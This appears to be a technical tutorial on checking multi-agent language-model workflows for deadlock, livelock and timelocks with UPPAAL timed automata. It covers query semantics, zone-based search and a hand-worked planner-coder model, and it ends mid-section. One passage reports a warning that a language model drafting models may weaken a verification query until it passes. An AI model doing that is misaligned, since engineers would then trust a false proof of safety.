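# Checking multi-agent AI workflows for deadlock with UPPAAL timed automata

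## Agents that wait for one another, and how a timed automaton describes them

A multi-agent AI workflow divides a job among several agents, which are programs in which a language model chooses the next message, tool call or hand-off. A hand-off passes a task to another agent, and the sender may then wait for a reply. Such a workflow can deadlock, which means it reaches a state where no process can ever take another action, however long one waits. UPPAAL is a model checker, a tool that takes a description of a system, including its time limits, and searches everything the described system could do. *A Tutorial on Uppaal 4.0* (Behrmann, David and Larsen, 2006) lists communication protocols and multimedia systems among its applications. The same search could in principle show, before any agent runs, that a set of agents will never all end up waiting.

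A planning agent might hand a programming task to a coding agent and wait for the result. The coding agent can't tell which of two databases the task concerns, so it asks the planner and waits for an answer. If the planner reads only results while it waits, both agents will wait forever, even though each does what its author intended. tianpan.co's *The Agent That Deadlocked Waiting on Another Agent* (2026) describes nearly the same situation, in which a researcher agent is waiting for a document from a retrieval agent, which is waiting for the researcher to clarify the query.

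Whether the pair gets stuck depends on which messages the planner accepts while it waits. In the documentation of Vstorm's subagent library, a subagent that asks a question pauses its task until the parent agent answers. The question comes back through the call the parent is already waiting on, so the parent receives it and the two don't end up waiting for each other. LangChain's *Running subagents in the background* describes a supervisor agent that calls a subagent as a tool and cannot reason about anything else until the call returns. A question sent by another route, such as a shared inbox, would go unread. OpenAI's multi-agent interface, still in beta, also gives agents messaging and waiting as basic operations. Staff at Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, confirmed in the forum thread *Subagent is stuck immediately in Stopped state* that some parent agents hang on "Waiting for subagent"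 forever. The cause could be a lost reply rather than a circular wait, since the two look the same to a user.

### Waiting for a resource and waiting for a message

The standard account of deadlock comes from operating systems. *System Deadlocks* (Coffman, Elphick and Shoshani, June 1971) gives four conditions that all hold when tasks deadlock over resources. Two coding agents that share a repository can meet all four. Only one agent can edit a file at a time (exclusive use). An agent keeps the file it has while it waits for another (hold and wait). Nobody can take a file from an agent before the agent has finished with it (no forced release). The first agent has the database schema and is waiting for the tests, which the second agent has while it waits for the schema (circular wait).

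This deadlock cannot occur if any one of the conditions is absent. Coffman and colleagues relay three ways to remove a condition: a task requests everything it needs at once, or it gives up what it holds when the system refuses a further request, or all tasks request resources in one fixed order. Some resources still require exclusive use, since two tasks cannot safely update one file at the same time. Giving up a file is also awkward for a coding agent, which would have to save or discard a half-finished edit. In *DPBench*, Hasan and BusiReddyGari (2026) tested language-model agents based on five models from 2025 in a simulated contest for shared resources. Deadlock rates ranged from 25% to 90% when all the agents acted at once.

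The planner and the coder hold no files. Each lacks a message, and in 1983 Chandy, Misra and Haas, in *Distributed Deadlock Detection*, gave that kind of waiting its own definition. A process that waits for resources needs every one it has requested, whereas a process that waits for messages can resume on any one message from a certain set of senders. A group of processes is in deadlock when

- every member is idle,
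- every member waits only for messages from members of the group, and
- no message is on its way between members.

The planner and the coder are deadlocked once the question has reached the planner's inbox and the planner has gone back to waiting. If the coder has a second source of answers, such as a human on call, they are not deadlocked, although each still waits for the other. The coordination system in *SyncPlan* (2026) draws an arrow from each waiting agent to the agent it waits for, looks for a circle of arrows at every time step, and replans when it finds one. This test is sound as long as no waiting agent has another way to proceed, because a circle proves deadlock only in that case.

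Chandy and colleagues count only idle processes as stuck, because no general method can decide whether a coder that is still computing will ever reply. Such a method would solve the halting problem. A language-model call that never returns therefore falls outside their definition. *Provable Coordination for LLM Agents via Message Sequence Charts* (2026) presents workflows that are free of deadlock by construction, but its guarantee also does not cover whether an individual model call terminates.

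### Searching every behaviour

*SyncPlan* finds a deadlock after it has happened. A designer can also prevent one kind of deadlock with messaging rules. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents* (2026), a blocking message wakes its recipient, and if the recipient then goes to sleep, the sender wakes, so two agents cannot both sleep while waiting for each other. Model checking requires no particular messaging rule. The engineer describes the workflow's rules, and the checker looks for every state the described system can reach.

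The planner and the coder make a small enough example to search by hand. Let the planner be either ready or waiting, and let the coder be idle, working or asking. A hand-off takes the planner from ready to waiting and the coder from idle to working; a result takes both back. While working, the coder may leave a question in the planner's inbox and move to asking. The planner answers questions only when it is ready. That gives six combinations on paper, but starting from ready and idle only three can ever occur:

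1. planner ready, coder idle;
2. planner waiting, coder working;
3. planner waiting, coder asking.

Nothing can happen from the third state. A model checker reports that state and the steps that lead to it, here a hand-off and then a question. This path is called a counterexample, and an engineer can replay it to see what went wrong. If the planner instead answers questions while it waits, the search covers the same three states, finds a possible next step from each, and so proves that the described workflow cannot deadlock. Test runs cannot prove this, because the coder may ask a question in only one run out of a hundred. However, the proof accounts for the coder's question only because someone included it in the description.

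### Locations, clocks, guards and invariants

This small description does not include time, but real workflows set timeouts, after which a waiting agent stops waiting and does something else. A timeout breaks the circular wait, but it can lead to livelock, in which the agents keep acting and the task does not advance. For example, if the planner gives up after 30 seconds and resends the task, and the coder asks the same question again, the two may repeat this exchange indefinitely. Which outcome occurs can depend on which agent's timeout expires first, so the description needs clocks.

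A timed automaton, which Rajeev Alur and David Dill introduced in a 1994 paper, is a state machine with clocks. Its nodes are called locations, and directed edges connect them. The clocks take non-negative real values and all advance at the same rate. An edge can have a guard, a condition that must hold for the automaton to take it, and can reset chosen clocks to zero. A location can have an invariant, a condition that must hold while the automaton stays there.

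Behrmann and colleagues write this as a tuple $(L, l_0, C, A, E, I)$. Here $L$ is the set of locations, $l_0$ the initial one, $C$ the set of clocks, $A$ the set of actions, $E$ the set of edges, and $I$ the function that assigns each location its invariant. Each edge has an action, a guard and a set of clocks to reset. Guards and invariants compare a clock, or the difference between two clocks, with a whole number, as in $x \le 30$ or $x - y < 5$, and may join several such comparisons with "and". A state is a pair $(l, u)$, where $l$ is the current location and $u$ gives the value of every clock. From there the automaton can do one of two things:

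- let $d$ units of time pass, moving to $(l, u+d)$, provided that $u+d'$ satisfies the invariant $I(l)$ for every $d'$ from 0 to $d$;
- take an edge, provided that $u$ satisfies the guard and the clock values after the reset satisfy the invariant of the new location.

In the planner's automaton, the hand-off resets a clock $x$ and leads to a location Waiting with the invariant $x \le 30$. One edge out of Waiting receives the result, and the other, with the guard $x \ge 30$, is the timeout. The result may arrive at any time up to $x = 30$. At $x = 30$ the invariant lets no more time pass, so the automaton must take the timeout unless the result arrives at that instant.

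Dolog, Larsen and colleagues (2026) summarise the difference in *UPPAAi* as "Guards allow, invariants force", and confusing the two can produce a deadlock in the model that the real system doesn't have. Behrmann and colleagues show this with an automaton that has one location and one edge, which resets the clock $x$. With the guard $x \ge 2$ and the invariant $x \le 3$, the edge is taken every two to three time units for ever. If the modeller instead writes the guard $2 \le x \le 3$ and no invariant, the automaton may wait until $x$ passes 3, after which the edge can never be taken again. A modeller who wrote the planner's timeout that way would get a report of deadlock even if the real timer worked perfectly.

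A single comparison can matter as much. Dolog and colleagues had Claude, Anthropic's language model, alter a model of Fischer's protocol, in which six processes compete for exclusive access to a shared resource. Each process writes its number into a shared variable within $k$ time units and must then wait longer than $k$ before it checks whether the number is still there. After Claude changed "longer than $k$" to "at least $k$", UPPAAL took 0.007 seconds to find a six-step run that breaks the exclusive access. The fault occurs only if one process checks at the last instant when another may still write, which random simulation would rarely hit. The same sort of coincidence occurs in an agent workflow when a result arrives just as the planner's timeout expires.

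### Joining automata through channels

A workflow needs several automata, one for each agent and perhaps one for each tool. UPPAAL combines them into a network. A state of the network consists of the location of every automaton and the values of all clocks and variables. The automata interact over named channels. On a channel called `task`, one automaton sends, written `task!`, and another receives, written `task?`.

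On a binary channel one sender pairs with one receiver, so if two coding agents are idle, the planner's `task!` can go to either, and the checker tries both. On a broadcast channel every automaton that can receive must do so, and the sender never waits for a receiver, so it suits an order to cancel all work. UPPAAL has two kinds of location in which time cannot pass. Other agents can act before an automaton leaves an urgent location, which suits a router that chooses the next agent in negligible time. When an automaton is in a committed location, the next step must leave that location or another committed one, so a planner can record a result and release a file lock with no other agent acting in between.

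According to UPPAAL's *Semantics*, a send on a binary channel happens only together with a matching receive. Agent messages often work differently. In *Self-Programmed Execution for Language-Model Agents*, for instance, an agent ordinarily leaves its message in an inbox and immediately takes another turn. This mismatch can hide a deadlock. If the coder's question to the planner is modelled as a send on a binary channel, and the waiting planner has no edge to receive it, the modelled coder can never send it. Its only possible step is to deliver the result, so the checker finds no deadlock. The real coder, however, posts its question and hangs. A faithful model must also include the inbox, either as a variable or as a separate automaton.

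### UPPAAL

UPPAAL's name combines Uppsala and Aalborg, the Swedish and Danish universities whose researchers released the first version in 1995. Aalborg University's *The new version of UPPAAL gathers the best in one tool* (2023) names Kim Guldstrand Larsen, a computer scientist there, as a co-founder. Version 5.0.0 came out on 21 June 2023, according to UPPAAL's *Changelog*, and is still the latest full release. The download page, UPPAAL's *Academic Licenses*, also offers a test version of 5.1.0 and experimental builds from 2026. The tool is free only for academic work, so a company checking its own agents needs a commercial licence.

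Version 5 of UPPAAL combines tools that used to be separate, according to its feature list. The symbolic model checker searches exhaustively and is the part that can prove a model free of deadlock. Statistical model checking estimates the probability of an event from many random runs. TIGA constructs controllers by treating control as a timed game against the environment, and Stratego uses learning to find controllers that perform well. All four use the same modelling language, so an engineer can first check whether a workflow ever deadlocks and then, with some added assumptions about probabilities, estimate how often it does.

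Writing a timed-automaton model has always taken an expert. *UPPAAi* is an attempt to change that by having a language model draft the automata and the queries, which UPPAAL then checks. Dolog and colleagues warn that a language model can confidently build the wrong abstraction or weaken a query until it passes. They also warn that verifying the automata does not verify the real system.

For agent workflows, that warning raises three questions. Do such workflows behave enough like timed automata for the check to apply? What does the model leave out when a language model chooses each message and nobody can list the possible messages in advance? How many agents, clocks and messages can a model include before the search becomes too large to finish? Even a small model can run into this size problem. When Dolog and colleagues checked a model of a conveyor belt that sorts boxes, a version with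 five separately named black boxes exceeded the time limit. Claude rewrote the model so that UPPAAL could treat identical boxes as interchangeable, and the check then took three seconds.

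## What UPPAAL's deadlock query proves and which waits it misses

To check a modelled workflow for deadlock, an engineer gives UPPAAL one line:

`A[] not deadlock`

UPPAAL's *Semantics of the Symbolic Queries* defines `A[] p` as true when every reachable state satisfies `p`. It defines `deadlock` as true of a state with locations $L$ and clock and variable values $v$ when no edge can be taken from $(L, v+d)$ for any delay $d \ge 0$ that the invariants permit, even if time can still pass.

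A planner that has waited 18 of its 30 seconds is not deadlocked, because its timeout becomes possible in another 12 seconds. The state is a deadlock if the planner has no timeout, the coder will never send, and nothing else in the model can act, even though the clocks keep running forever.

The definition applies to the whole network, so `deadlock` is false whenever any automaton can take an action, immediately or after a delay. This accounts for most of the waits that the query misses.

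The query is equivalent to `not E<> deadlock`, where `E<> p` is true when at least one reachable state satisfies `p`. So UPPAAL looks for a deadlocked state and can stop as soon as it finds one, but it has to cover the entire state space to prove that there is none.

### Covering infinitely many clock values

Clocks take real values, so even a single planner with a timeout has infinitely many states. UPPAAL groups these into symbolic states. Each symbolic state is a pair $(l, Z)$, where $l$ is a location and $Z$ is a zone, a set of clock values defined by bounds on single clocks and on differences between two clocks. In a network, $l$ includes the locations of all the automata and the values of their variables.

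Bouyer, Gastin and colleagues (2022), in *Zone-based verification of timed automata*, describe how the search computes what follows from a symbolic state. For an edge with guard $g$ that resets the clocks in $Y$, the checker keeps the values in $Z$ that satisfy $g$, sets the clocks in $Y$ to zero, and then lets time pass. With the invariant $I(l')$ of the new location added, the new zone is

$$Z' = \overrightarrow{\big([Y](Z \cap g) \cap I(l')\big)} \cap I(l'),$$

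where $[Y]$ is the reset and the arrow adds every later moment. The result is always another zone.

In one example, a hand-off sets the planner's clock $x$ and the coder's clock $y$ to zero. The planner enters Waiting, with the invariant $x \le 30$. The coder reads the task for 5 to 10 seconds, then starts a tool call and resets $y$. While the coder reads, $x$ and $y$ are equal and lie between 0 and 10. The guard $y \ge 5$ on the edge that starts the tool call restricts both clocks to values from 5 to 10. The reset then sets $y$ to 0 and leaves $x$ unchanged. After that, both clocks rise at the same rate, so their difference stays fixed, and the planner's invariant limits $x$ to 30. The zone during the tool call is therefore $5 \le x - y \le 10$, with $y \ge 0$ and $x \le 30$.

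A program can store this as a difference bound matrix. The matrix has a row and a column for each clock and one more for a fictitious clock that always reads 0. Each entry is an upper bound on the row's clock minus the column's clock:

$$
\begin{array}{c|ccc}
 & 0 & x & y \\ \hline
0 & 0 & -5 & 0 \\
x & 30 & 0 & 10 \\
y & 25 & -5 & 0
\end{array}
$$

The $-5$ in the top row stands for $0 - x \le -5$, or $x \ge 5$. (A full matrix also records whether each bound is strict.) The number 25 does not appear in any guard or invariant. The checker derives it from $x \le 30$ and $y - x \le -5$ by treating the matrix as a table of distances and computing the shortest path between every two clocks. Once every implied bound is explicit, the checker can test whether one zone contains another by comparing their matrices entry by entry. It uses this test constantly to discard a new symbolic state if it has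 already found one with the same location and a zone that contains the new one. The search ends when no new symbolic states remain.

Without a further device the search might never end. Suppose that the planner waits with no time limit while the coder sends a progress message every second and resets $y$ each time. The difference $x - y$ is 1 after the first message, 2 after the second, and so on, and every message produces a new zone. The remedy is to widen the zones, which the literature calls extrapolation. If no guard or invariant compares $x$ with anything above 30, the automaton behaves in the same way at $x = 31$ as at $x = 4000$. Let $M(x)$ be the largest constant with which the model compares $x$. Behrmann, Bouyer and colleagues, in *Lower and Upper Bounds in Zone Based Abstractions of Timed Automata*, give the rule for the matrix:

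- an entry in the row of clock $x_i$ that exceeds $M(x_i)$ becomes infinite;
- an entry in the column of clock $x_j$ that is below $-M(x_j)$ becomes $-M(x_j)$, with a strict bound;
- every other entry stays as it is.

With $M(x) = 30$, the zones after the 31st message and after every later message widen to the same zone, so the search stops. In general, widening leaves only finitely many matrices. It adds clock values that the real automaton might never have, but as long as no guard compares two clocks, it never makes an unreachable location look reachable.

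### Testing a zone for deadlock

A symbolic state can have a successor and still contain a deadlock, because some of its clock values may allow the next action while others never will. The checker has to find the values from which some action is still possible and subtract them from the zone, and any values that remain are deadlocked.

Suppose the tool call in the example takes at least 22 seconds, so the edge that delivers the result has the guard $y \ge 22$, and the modeller forgets the planner's timeout edge. The result can arrive only if $y$ reaches 22 before $x$ passes 30, which requires $x - y \le 8$. Subtracting these values from the zone in the matrix leaves $8 < x - y \le 10$, so the model deadlocks whenever the coder starts its tool call more than 8 seconds after the hand-off. If the modeller restores the timeout edge with the guard $x \ge 30$, the model can wait until $x = 30$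 from any point in the zone and take that edge, so the subtraction leaves nothing.

*Exemplifying parametric timed specifications over signals with bounded behavior* (2022) spells out this subtraction for one edge of a run, in a related class of automata. UPPAAL's detector also computes which part of a symbolic state is not deadlocked, according to an old report in its bug tracker. The report describes a fault that made the detector miss a deadlock at $x = 450$, $y = 0$, because the code let an edge reset a clock at any moment without checking that the invariant also held. The developers fixed the fault in versions 3.4 and 3.5, long before the current release, but a verdict of "no deadlock" still depends on the checker's code as well as on the theory.

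The subtraction also limits how far the checker may widen. Behrmann, Bouyer and colleagues developed a coarser widening that keeps two constants for each clock, the largest in any lower bound ($x \ge c$) and the largest in any upper bound ($x \le c$). In their introductory example, a clock has a lower bound of ten and an upper bound of a million, and the coarser method needs about ten zones where the classical one needs about a million. The classical method merges clock values only if each can match the other's steps, a relation called bisimulation. The coarser method requires a match in only one direction. That is enough to decide whether a location is reachable, but Behrmann, Bouyer and colleagues point out that it does not preserve deadlock.

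Suppose a router enters an urgent location at most 5 seconds after the hand-off, as measured by clock $x$, and its only way out has the guard $x \le 25$. The router can always leave. But if no guard tests $x$ from below, the coarser widening drops the upper bound of 5 and adds values such as $x = 40$, at which the router cannot leave. These values would cause a false alarm in a search for deadlock. They are harmless in a search for reachable locations, because any location reachable from them is also reachable from $x = 5$.

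UPPAAL avoids this if the user leaves the setting on Automatic. According to UPPAAL's *Options Menu*, Automatic selects Local for queries that contain the word `deadlock` and for the liveness queries described below, and the coarser Lower/Upper for ordinary reachability queries. Local is safer, but it means a deadlock check may have to store more zones than a reachability check on the same model.

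Guards that compare two clocks, such as $x - y < 3$, need a third setting, called Difference. Bouyer and colleagues present an automaton with such guards for which every widening to a finite set of zones is unsound, because it makes an unreachable location appear reachable. Workflow models can usually avoid such guards, since a timeout compares one clock with one number. Variables are harder to avoid. Jensen, Jensen and Larsen (2023), in *Dynamic Extrapolation in Extended Timed Automata*, note that the theory normally covers only classical timed automata, whereas UPPAAL's models also contain discrete data and C-like code. In an agent workflow, this problem is likely to arise with a retry delay that doubles after each failure, because the largest constant is then not written in any guard.

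### Workflows that finish

The planner receives the last result and moves to Done. The coder goes back to Idle, and neither has anything left to do.

By UPPAAL's definition this is a deadlock, and `A[] not deadlock` fails on a workflow that did exactly what its designer wanted. The engineer can exempt the intended ending:

`A[] (deadlock imply (Planner.Done && Coder.Idle))`

Another way is to give Done an edge back to itself, so that an action is always available once the planner gets there. This is riskier, because the deadlock query then misses a coder that is still stuck.

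The exemption allows the workflow to stop at `Planner.Done` but doesn't require it to get there. A second query, `E<> Planner.Done`, checks that at least one run does. *LLM-based Framework for Generating and Verifying Parallel DEVS Statecharts* (2026) uses both kinds of check on simulation models drafted by a language model, with `A[] not deadlock` for the system and a reachability query of the form `E<> system.phase` for its phases. Adding the reachability query takes little work and can catch a model that avoids deadlock only because a wrong guard keeps it circling in its first few states.

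### Two agents stuck while a third keeps working

The planner and the coder wait for each other for good. A monitoring agent reads the logs every ten seconds.

The monitor can always act, so no state is a deadlock and the query passes. This is a partial deadlock, in which some agents are stuck forever while others continue. Almost any production workflow has a component like the monitor, such as a scheduler, a health check or a user interface that polls for updates. For such workflows, `A[] not deadlock` alone proves very little about the agents that do the work.

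The computer scientist Wiktor Daszczuk has worked on this problem for years. *Deadlock and Termination Detection using IMDS Formalism and Model Checking. Version 2* (2017) argues that "classical" model checking can neither identify partial deadlocks nor tell deadlock from termination. For a general-purpose query that is right. It is too strong if the engineer knows which wait to look at, because UPPAAL has a leads-to query:

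`Coder.Asking --> Coder.Working`

UPPAAL treats `p --> q` as shorthand for `A[] (p imply A<> q)`, where `A<> q` means that every run eventually reaches a state satisfying `q`. The query above requires that whenever the coder asks a question, it eventually gets back to work on every run. If the monitor keeps polling and the planner does not receive questions, the run can continue forever with the coder in Asking, so the query fails.

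A leads-to query can also fail when no agent is stuck. UPPAAL allows a run to stay in one location forever if the invariants permit it. If the planner can answer the question but no invariant forces it to do so by a deadline, UPPAAL will return a counterexample in which the planner never answers. To pass a leads-to query, a model needs a time limit on every step. For a language-model call, that limit has to come from a timeout in the real system, since otherwise the modeller has assumed a deadline that the system doesn't enforce.

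Daszczuk's own method separates "stuck for good" from "not forced to move". It uses a formalism called IMDS, the Integrated Model of Distributed Systems, in which a system consists of nodes, each with a current state and a set of pending messages. An action consumes one message together with the node's state, and produces the node's next state and usually a new message. (Daszczuk's "agents" are the chains of messages that travel between nodes, so a language-model agent corresponds to a node.) Daszczuk (2022), in *Modeling and Verification of Asynchronous Systems Using Timed Integrated Model of Distributed Systems*, attaches two facts to each node $s$. $D_s$ is true when at least one message is pending at $s$, and $E_s$ is true when the node is ready to act on one. The node can deadlock if

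$$\mathbf{EF}\,\mathbf{AG}\,(D_s \wedge \neg E_s),$$

which means that the system can reach a point from which, whatever happens next, a message is waiting at $s$ and $s$ can never act on it. The coder's question in the inbox of a planner that accepts only results fits this exactly. The formula mentions no particular location or message, so a tool can test it for every node without any help from the user. A separate formula tests for termination.

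UPPAAL cannot run this check as written. **EF** and **AG** correspond to `E<>` and `A[]`, and UPPAAL's documentation states that it does not implement nested formulas. Daszczuk's tool Dedan does the test itself, but it lists states one by one and suits only small and medium systems. It exports larger ones, with more than about ten complicated nodes, to UPPAAL, where the engineer needs a query without nesting. If the model has a variable `question` that is 1 while the coder's question lies unread, one candidate is

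`question == 1 --> question == 0`

When this query holds, the planner cannot be stuck with the question unread, since a question that stayed pending forever would violate it. When it fails, someone has to read the counterexample to find out whether the cause is a partial deadlock or merely a run in which the question keeps being postponed. Neither this query nor Daszczuk's node formula covers a lost reply, because the waiting agent's inbox is then empty. A lost reply may have caused the parent agents in Cursor to hang. A leads-to query on the waiting location does cover this case, provided the model allows messages to get lost.

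There is some evidence that people overlook such deadlocks when they read a design. *Static and Dynamic Verification of Space Systems Using Asynchronous Observer Agents* mentions about 300 students who ran their solutions to synchronisation exercises through Daszczuk's verifier. About 10% found a deadlock, although their teachers had already approved the solutions.

Daszczuk's timed examples show that a model can be free of deadlock only because of the delays it assumes. In one of them, two processes each need two semaphores, which are locks that one process can hold at a time, and they request them in opposite orders, like the two coding agents that needed the schema and the tests. When each step before a request takes less than one time unit, the system deadlocks. When the first process's opening step takes 8 to 9 units instead, the deadlock disappears, because the second process has taken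 both semaphores before the first requests any, but the order of requests is still faulty. In a larger model of automated vehicles that share road segments, wide time ranges of 1 to 10 units gave the same deadlock as a model without time, and narrower ranges removed it. If a language model's delays are uncertain, the engineer should check the widest range that could plausibly occur, since a proof that assumes one agent is always slower than another no longer holds if that agent is ever faster.

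### Retries that never get anywhere

If the planner resends the task after every timeout and the coder keeps repeating its question, the deadlock query passes, because agents in a livelock never stop acting. The query that exposes the livelock is

`Planner.Waiting --> Planner.Done`

In an example from UPPAAL's documentation, an automaton that enters a location called Fault must at first go on to Recover. After one recovery, a variable opens a second way out of Fault, to Workaround, from which the automaton can return to Fault and repeat the loop forever. The query `P.Fault --> P.Recover` fails even though the first fault always leads to a recovery, because it applies to every occurrence of Fault. An agent workflow could do the same if it always completes its first task but then loops on the second because an old answer is still in its memory. A test that runs one task from a fresh start would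 not find this. UPPAAL's simulator can replay the counterexample and marks the repeating steps in red.

Leads-to queries generally take more computation than deadlock queries. Bouyer and colleagues explain that a checker looking for endless runs cannot discard a zone just because a larger one contains it. In the basic method, it can discard a zone only if it equals one already found, which substantially increases the number of zones.

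A designer who has a deadline in mind can often avoid that cost. Let a clock `total` start at the first hand-off and ignore all retries, and let a variable `busy` be true until the result arrives. Then

`A[] (busy imply total <= 300)`

requires every task to finish within 300 seconds. Behrmann and Larsen, in *Intro to UPPAAL*, call this kind of property bounded liveness. It needs only an ordinary search for a reachable bad state, and a livelock violates it as soon as `total` passes 300. It is also closer to what the user of a workflow wants, since an answer that is certain to come eventually may still come too late. The query does depend on the clock being able to reach 300.

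### Models in which time stops

The coder sends the planner "still working" messages, and the model sets no minimum interval between them. The planner must leave Waiting by 30 seconds, but its timeout edge is missing.

This model adds progress messages to the model behind the matrix. If the coder starts its tool call 9 seconds after the hand-off, the result cannot arrive by $x = 30$. At that point the planner's invariant prevents any more time from passing, so the planner never gets its answer, but the coder can still send progress messages endlessly in the same instant. Because of these messages, `A[] not deadlock` passes, although the subtraction found a deadlock in the same model without them. The query for the 300-second deadline also passes, because `total` never exceeds 30.

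A state from which time cannot advance without limit is a timelock. Bowman, Gómez and Su (2004), in *How to stop time stopping*, sort the ways in which a timed automaton can get stuck into three kinds:

| Kind | Can actions continue? | Can time continue? | Does `A[] not deadlock` fail? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pure actionlock | no | yes | yes |
| Time-actionlock | no | no | yes |
| Zeno-timelock | yes, infinitely many | only up to a bound | not because of this state |

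A pure actionlock is the ordinary deadlock, in which two agents wait for each other while time keeps passing. A time-actionlock typically arises when an invariant forces an automaton to synchronise when no partner is ready. In an example from Bowman and colleagues, one automaton must send within 5 time units, and the other can receive only after that. In a zeno-timelock, like the one with the progress messages, infinitely many actions happen in a finite time.

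Unlike ordinary waiting, a timelock in one automaton spreads to all the others, because they share the passage of time. In *Time and Action Lock Freedom Properties for Timed Automata*, Bowman imagines a tester on the Moon and a system on Earth that never communicate. If the model of the system stops time, the tester stops too. Some researchers regard this as useful because a timelock, like a contradiction in logic, exposes an inconsistent specification. Bowman disagrees because parallel processes are not logical statements and nothing in the real world corresponds to time stopping. An engineer checking an agent workflow can accept both points, because the timelock exposes a mistake in the model, and query results from that model are not reliable evidence about the agents.

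Bowman avoids time-actionlocks by using a different kind of automaton, in which a deadline can force an action only when the action is possible. UPPAAL keeps invariants, so the modeller has to prevent the problem. For a waiting agent, a timeout edge does this if it needs no partner and is enabled when the invariant expires. When UPPAAL reports a deadlock, the query alone does not show whether time can still pass in the final state. The engineer has to check that state against the invariants before concluding that the workflow is at fault.

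Zeno-timelocks are harder to find. Bowman, Gómez and Su describe a test that adds a small independent automaton with its own clock $t$, the invariant $t \le 1$, and a loop that resets $t$ when it equals 1. The query

`(t==0) --> (t==1)`

then checks that another unit of time always passes. If it holds, the model has no timelocks. If it fails, the model may still be sound, because the query requires time to advance on every run, whereas freedom from timelocks requires only that it can advance on some run from each state. The exact condition would be `A[] (t==0 imply E<> t==1)`, which is nested and so beyond UPPAAL. The older model checker Kronos could verify an exact condition, though at a price that might exceed that of all the other checks.

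The same difference affects leads-to queries in general. Restoring the planner's timeout edge removes the timelock, but the coder can still send infinitely many progress messages before the 30 seconds are up, so `Planner.Waiting --> Planner.Done` fails. Unlimited speed in a model can therefore cause a false pass on a deadlock query or a false failure on a leads-to query.

Checking the diagram itself can rule out both errors. The computer scientist Stavros Tripakis calls an automaton strongly non-zeno if every loop in it resets some clock and has a guard that requires this clock to exceed a fixed positive amount. Each trip round the loop then takes at least that long. If every automaton in a network has this property, so does the network. Bowman and colleagues proved that a weaker condition is enough. When two loops synchronise, only one of them needs the property, although loops that don't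 synchronise still need it. *A Tool for the Syntactic Detection of Zeno-timelocks in Timed Automata* (Bowman, Gomez and Su, 2005) presents a program that reads an UPPAAL model and lists the loops that might cause trouble. Because it explores no states, the program is fast but also lists some harmless loops.

They tried it on a model of CSMA/CD, the protocol that computers on an Ethernet cable use to avoid transmitting at the same time. The model looked reasonable but contained a zeno-timelock, which hid a time-actionlock. One of the suspect loops let a station signal to the software above it that it was still transmitting, any number of times and with no minimum interval between signals. A coding agent's progress messages have the same structure.

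Bowman and colleagues wrote in 2004 that UPPAAL had no check for zeno-timelocks. The current documentation lists five forms of symbolic query and the `deadlock` property, none of which tests directly for timelocks or infinitely fast runs. For statistical model checking, UPPAAL assumes that the model has neither and leaves the user to ensure this. In the example, the fix is to add a clock $h$ that the coder resets with each progress message, and to allow the next message only when $h \ge 1$. The messages then cannot continue once time has stopped at $x = 30$, so `A[] not deadlock` detects the missing timeout.

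## A two-agent hand-off with timeouts, modelled and checked by hand

The planner and the coder fit into a single model with two clocks, small enough to check on paper. The planner hands off a task and waits for the result. The coder works for 5 to 20 seconds and then either returns the result or asks a question that the planner's code does not read. In UPPAAL this takes two automata with five edges:

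| Agent | From | Guard | Channel | Clock reset | To |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner | Idle | | `task!` | $x$ | WaitResult |
| Planner | WaitResult | | `result?` | | Done |
| Coder | Ready | | `task?` | $y$ | Work |
| Coder | Work | $y \ge 5$ | `result!` | | Ready |
| Coder | Work | $y \ge 5$ | `question!` | $y$ | WaitAnswer |

Work has the invariant $y \le 20$, so the coder must leave it before $y$ exceeds 20. `task` and `result` are binary channels. `question` is a broadcast channel with no receiver, since the real coder can post a question that nobody reads. No edge leaves WaitAnswer because no answer ever comes.

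Two edges leave Work under the same guard, and the coder can take either one. This free choice represents the language model's output. UPPAAL explores both edges at every moment between $y = 5$ and $y = 20$.

The workflow may stop once the planner has its result, so the query is

`A[] (deadlock imply Planner.Done)`

Dolog and colleagues use the same form for their conveyor belt property, which requires every box to be in the right place whenever the model comes to rest. They also advise trusting a property only after it has failed on a deliberately broken model. The model above is broken on purpose, and the variants below are attempts to repair it. The last column shows whether `Planner.WaitResult --> Planner.Done` holds, which requires every hand-off to end in a result.

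| Variant | Behaviour | Deadlock query | Leads-to query |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | neither agent limits its wait | fails | fails |
| B | planner returns to Idle after 30 s | fails | fails |
| C | planner restarts its wait every 30 s | passes | fails |
| D, 30 s | like B, and the coder sends a guess 10 s after asking | fails | fails |
| D, 31 s | the same with a planner timeout of 31 s | passes | passes |
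| E | like D with 31 s, but Work has no time limit | fails | fails |
| F | like D with any planner timeout, and Idle accepts late results | passes | passes |
| F, no limit | like F, but Work has no time limit | passes | fails |

### A timeout for the planner alone

Without timeouts (variant A), the agents get stuck just as they did in the untimed example. In the two-action counterexample, the coder asks a question at least 5 seconds after the hand-off, which leaves the agents in WaitResult and WaitAnswer. If the coder sends a result instead, they end in Done and Ready, where the query allows them to stop.

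Variant B tries to fix the deadlock by giving the planner a timeout, but this only postpones the deadlock until 30 seconds after the hand-off. WaitResult has the invariant $x \le 30$, and an edge with the guard $x \ge 30$ leads back to Idle so that the planner can try again. Once there, it can't hand off the task again, because `task!` needs a coder in Ready and the coder is still in WaitAnswer.

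Variant C keeps the planner in WaitResult and resets $x$ at each timeout. The planner can now always act again within 30 seconds, so the deadlock query passes, but the coder is stuck for good and the planner is in a livelock, with the task no nearer to completion. The leads-to query fails, with a counterexample in which the planner's timeout repeats forever. Variant B would behave in much the same way if the planner could leave its task in an inbox. The planner would post the task, wait 30 seconds and post it again.

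The clock $y$ keeps rising during this livelock. It lies between 10 and 25 at the first timeout, between 40 and 55 at the second, and so on. The search still ends because nothing tests $y$ once the coder is in WaitAnswer. Behrmann and colleagues describe how UPPAAL detects such inactive clocks automatically and ignores their values.

*TraceFix* (Xia, Li and colleagues, 2026) checks agent protocols for deadlock but deliberately not for livelock, because some endless loops are legitimate, such as a reviewer who may reject a draft any number of times. That is a fair objection to requiring every workflow to terminate. In this hand-off, though, a planner that repeats its 30-second wait for ever would pass a check limited to deadlock.

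### Timeouts for both agents

In variant D the coder has a timeout too. Ten seconds after asking, it sends its best guess as the result and returns to Ready. Vstorm's *Parent-Child Questions* similarly suggests instructing subagents to proceed on the most reasonable assumption after a long wait, and to document it. In the model, WaitAnswer gets the invariant $y \le 10$ and an edge with the guard $y \ge 10$ that sends `result!`. An instruction in a prompt would not justify that invariant, because a language model may ignore the instruction or act late, so the real coder needs a timer in ordinary code.

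When the planner's own timeout expires, it goes back to Idle, as in variant B. Whether this works depends on a difference of one second.

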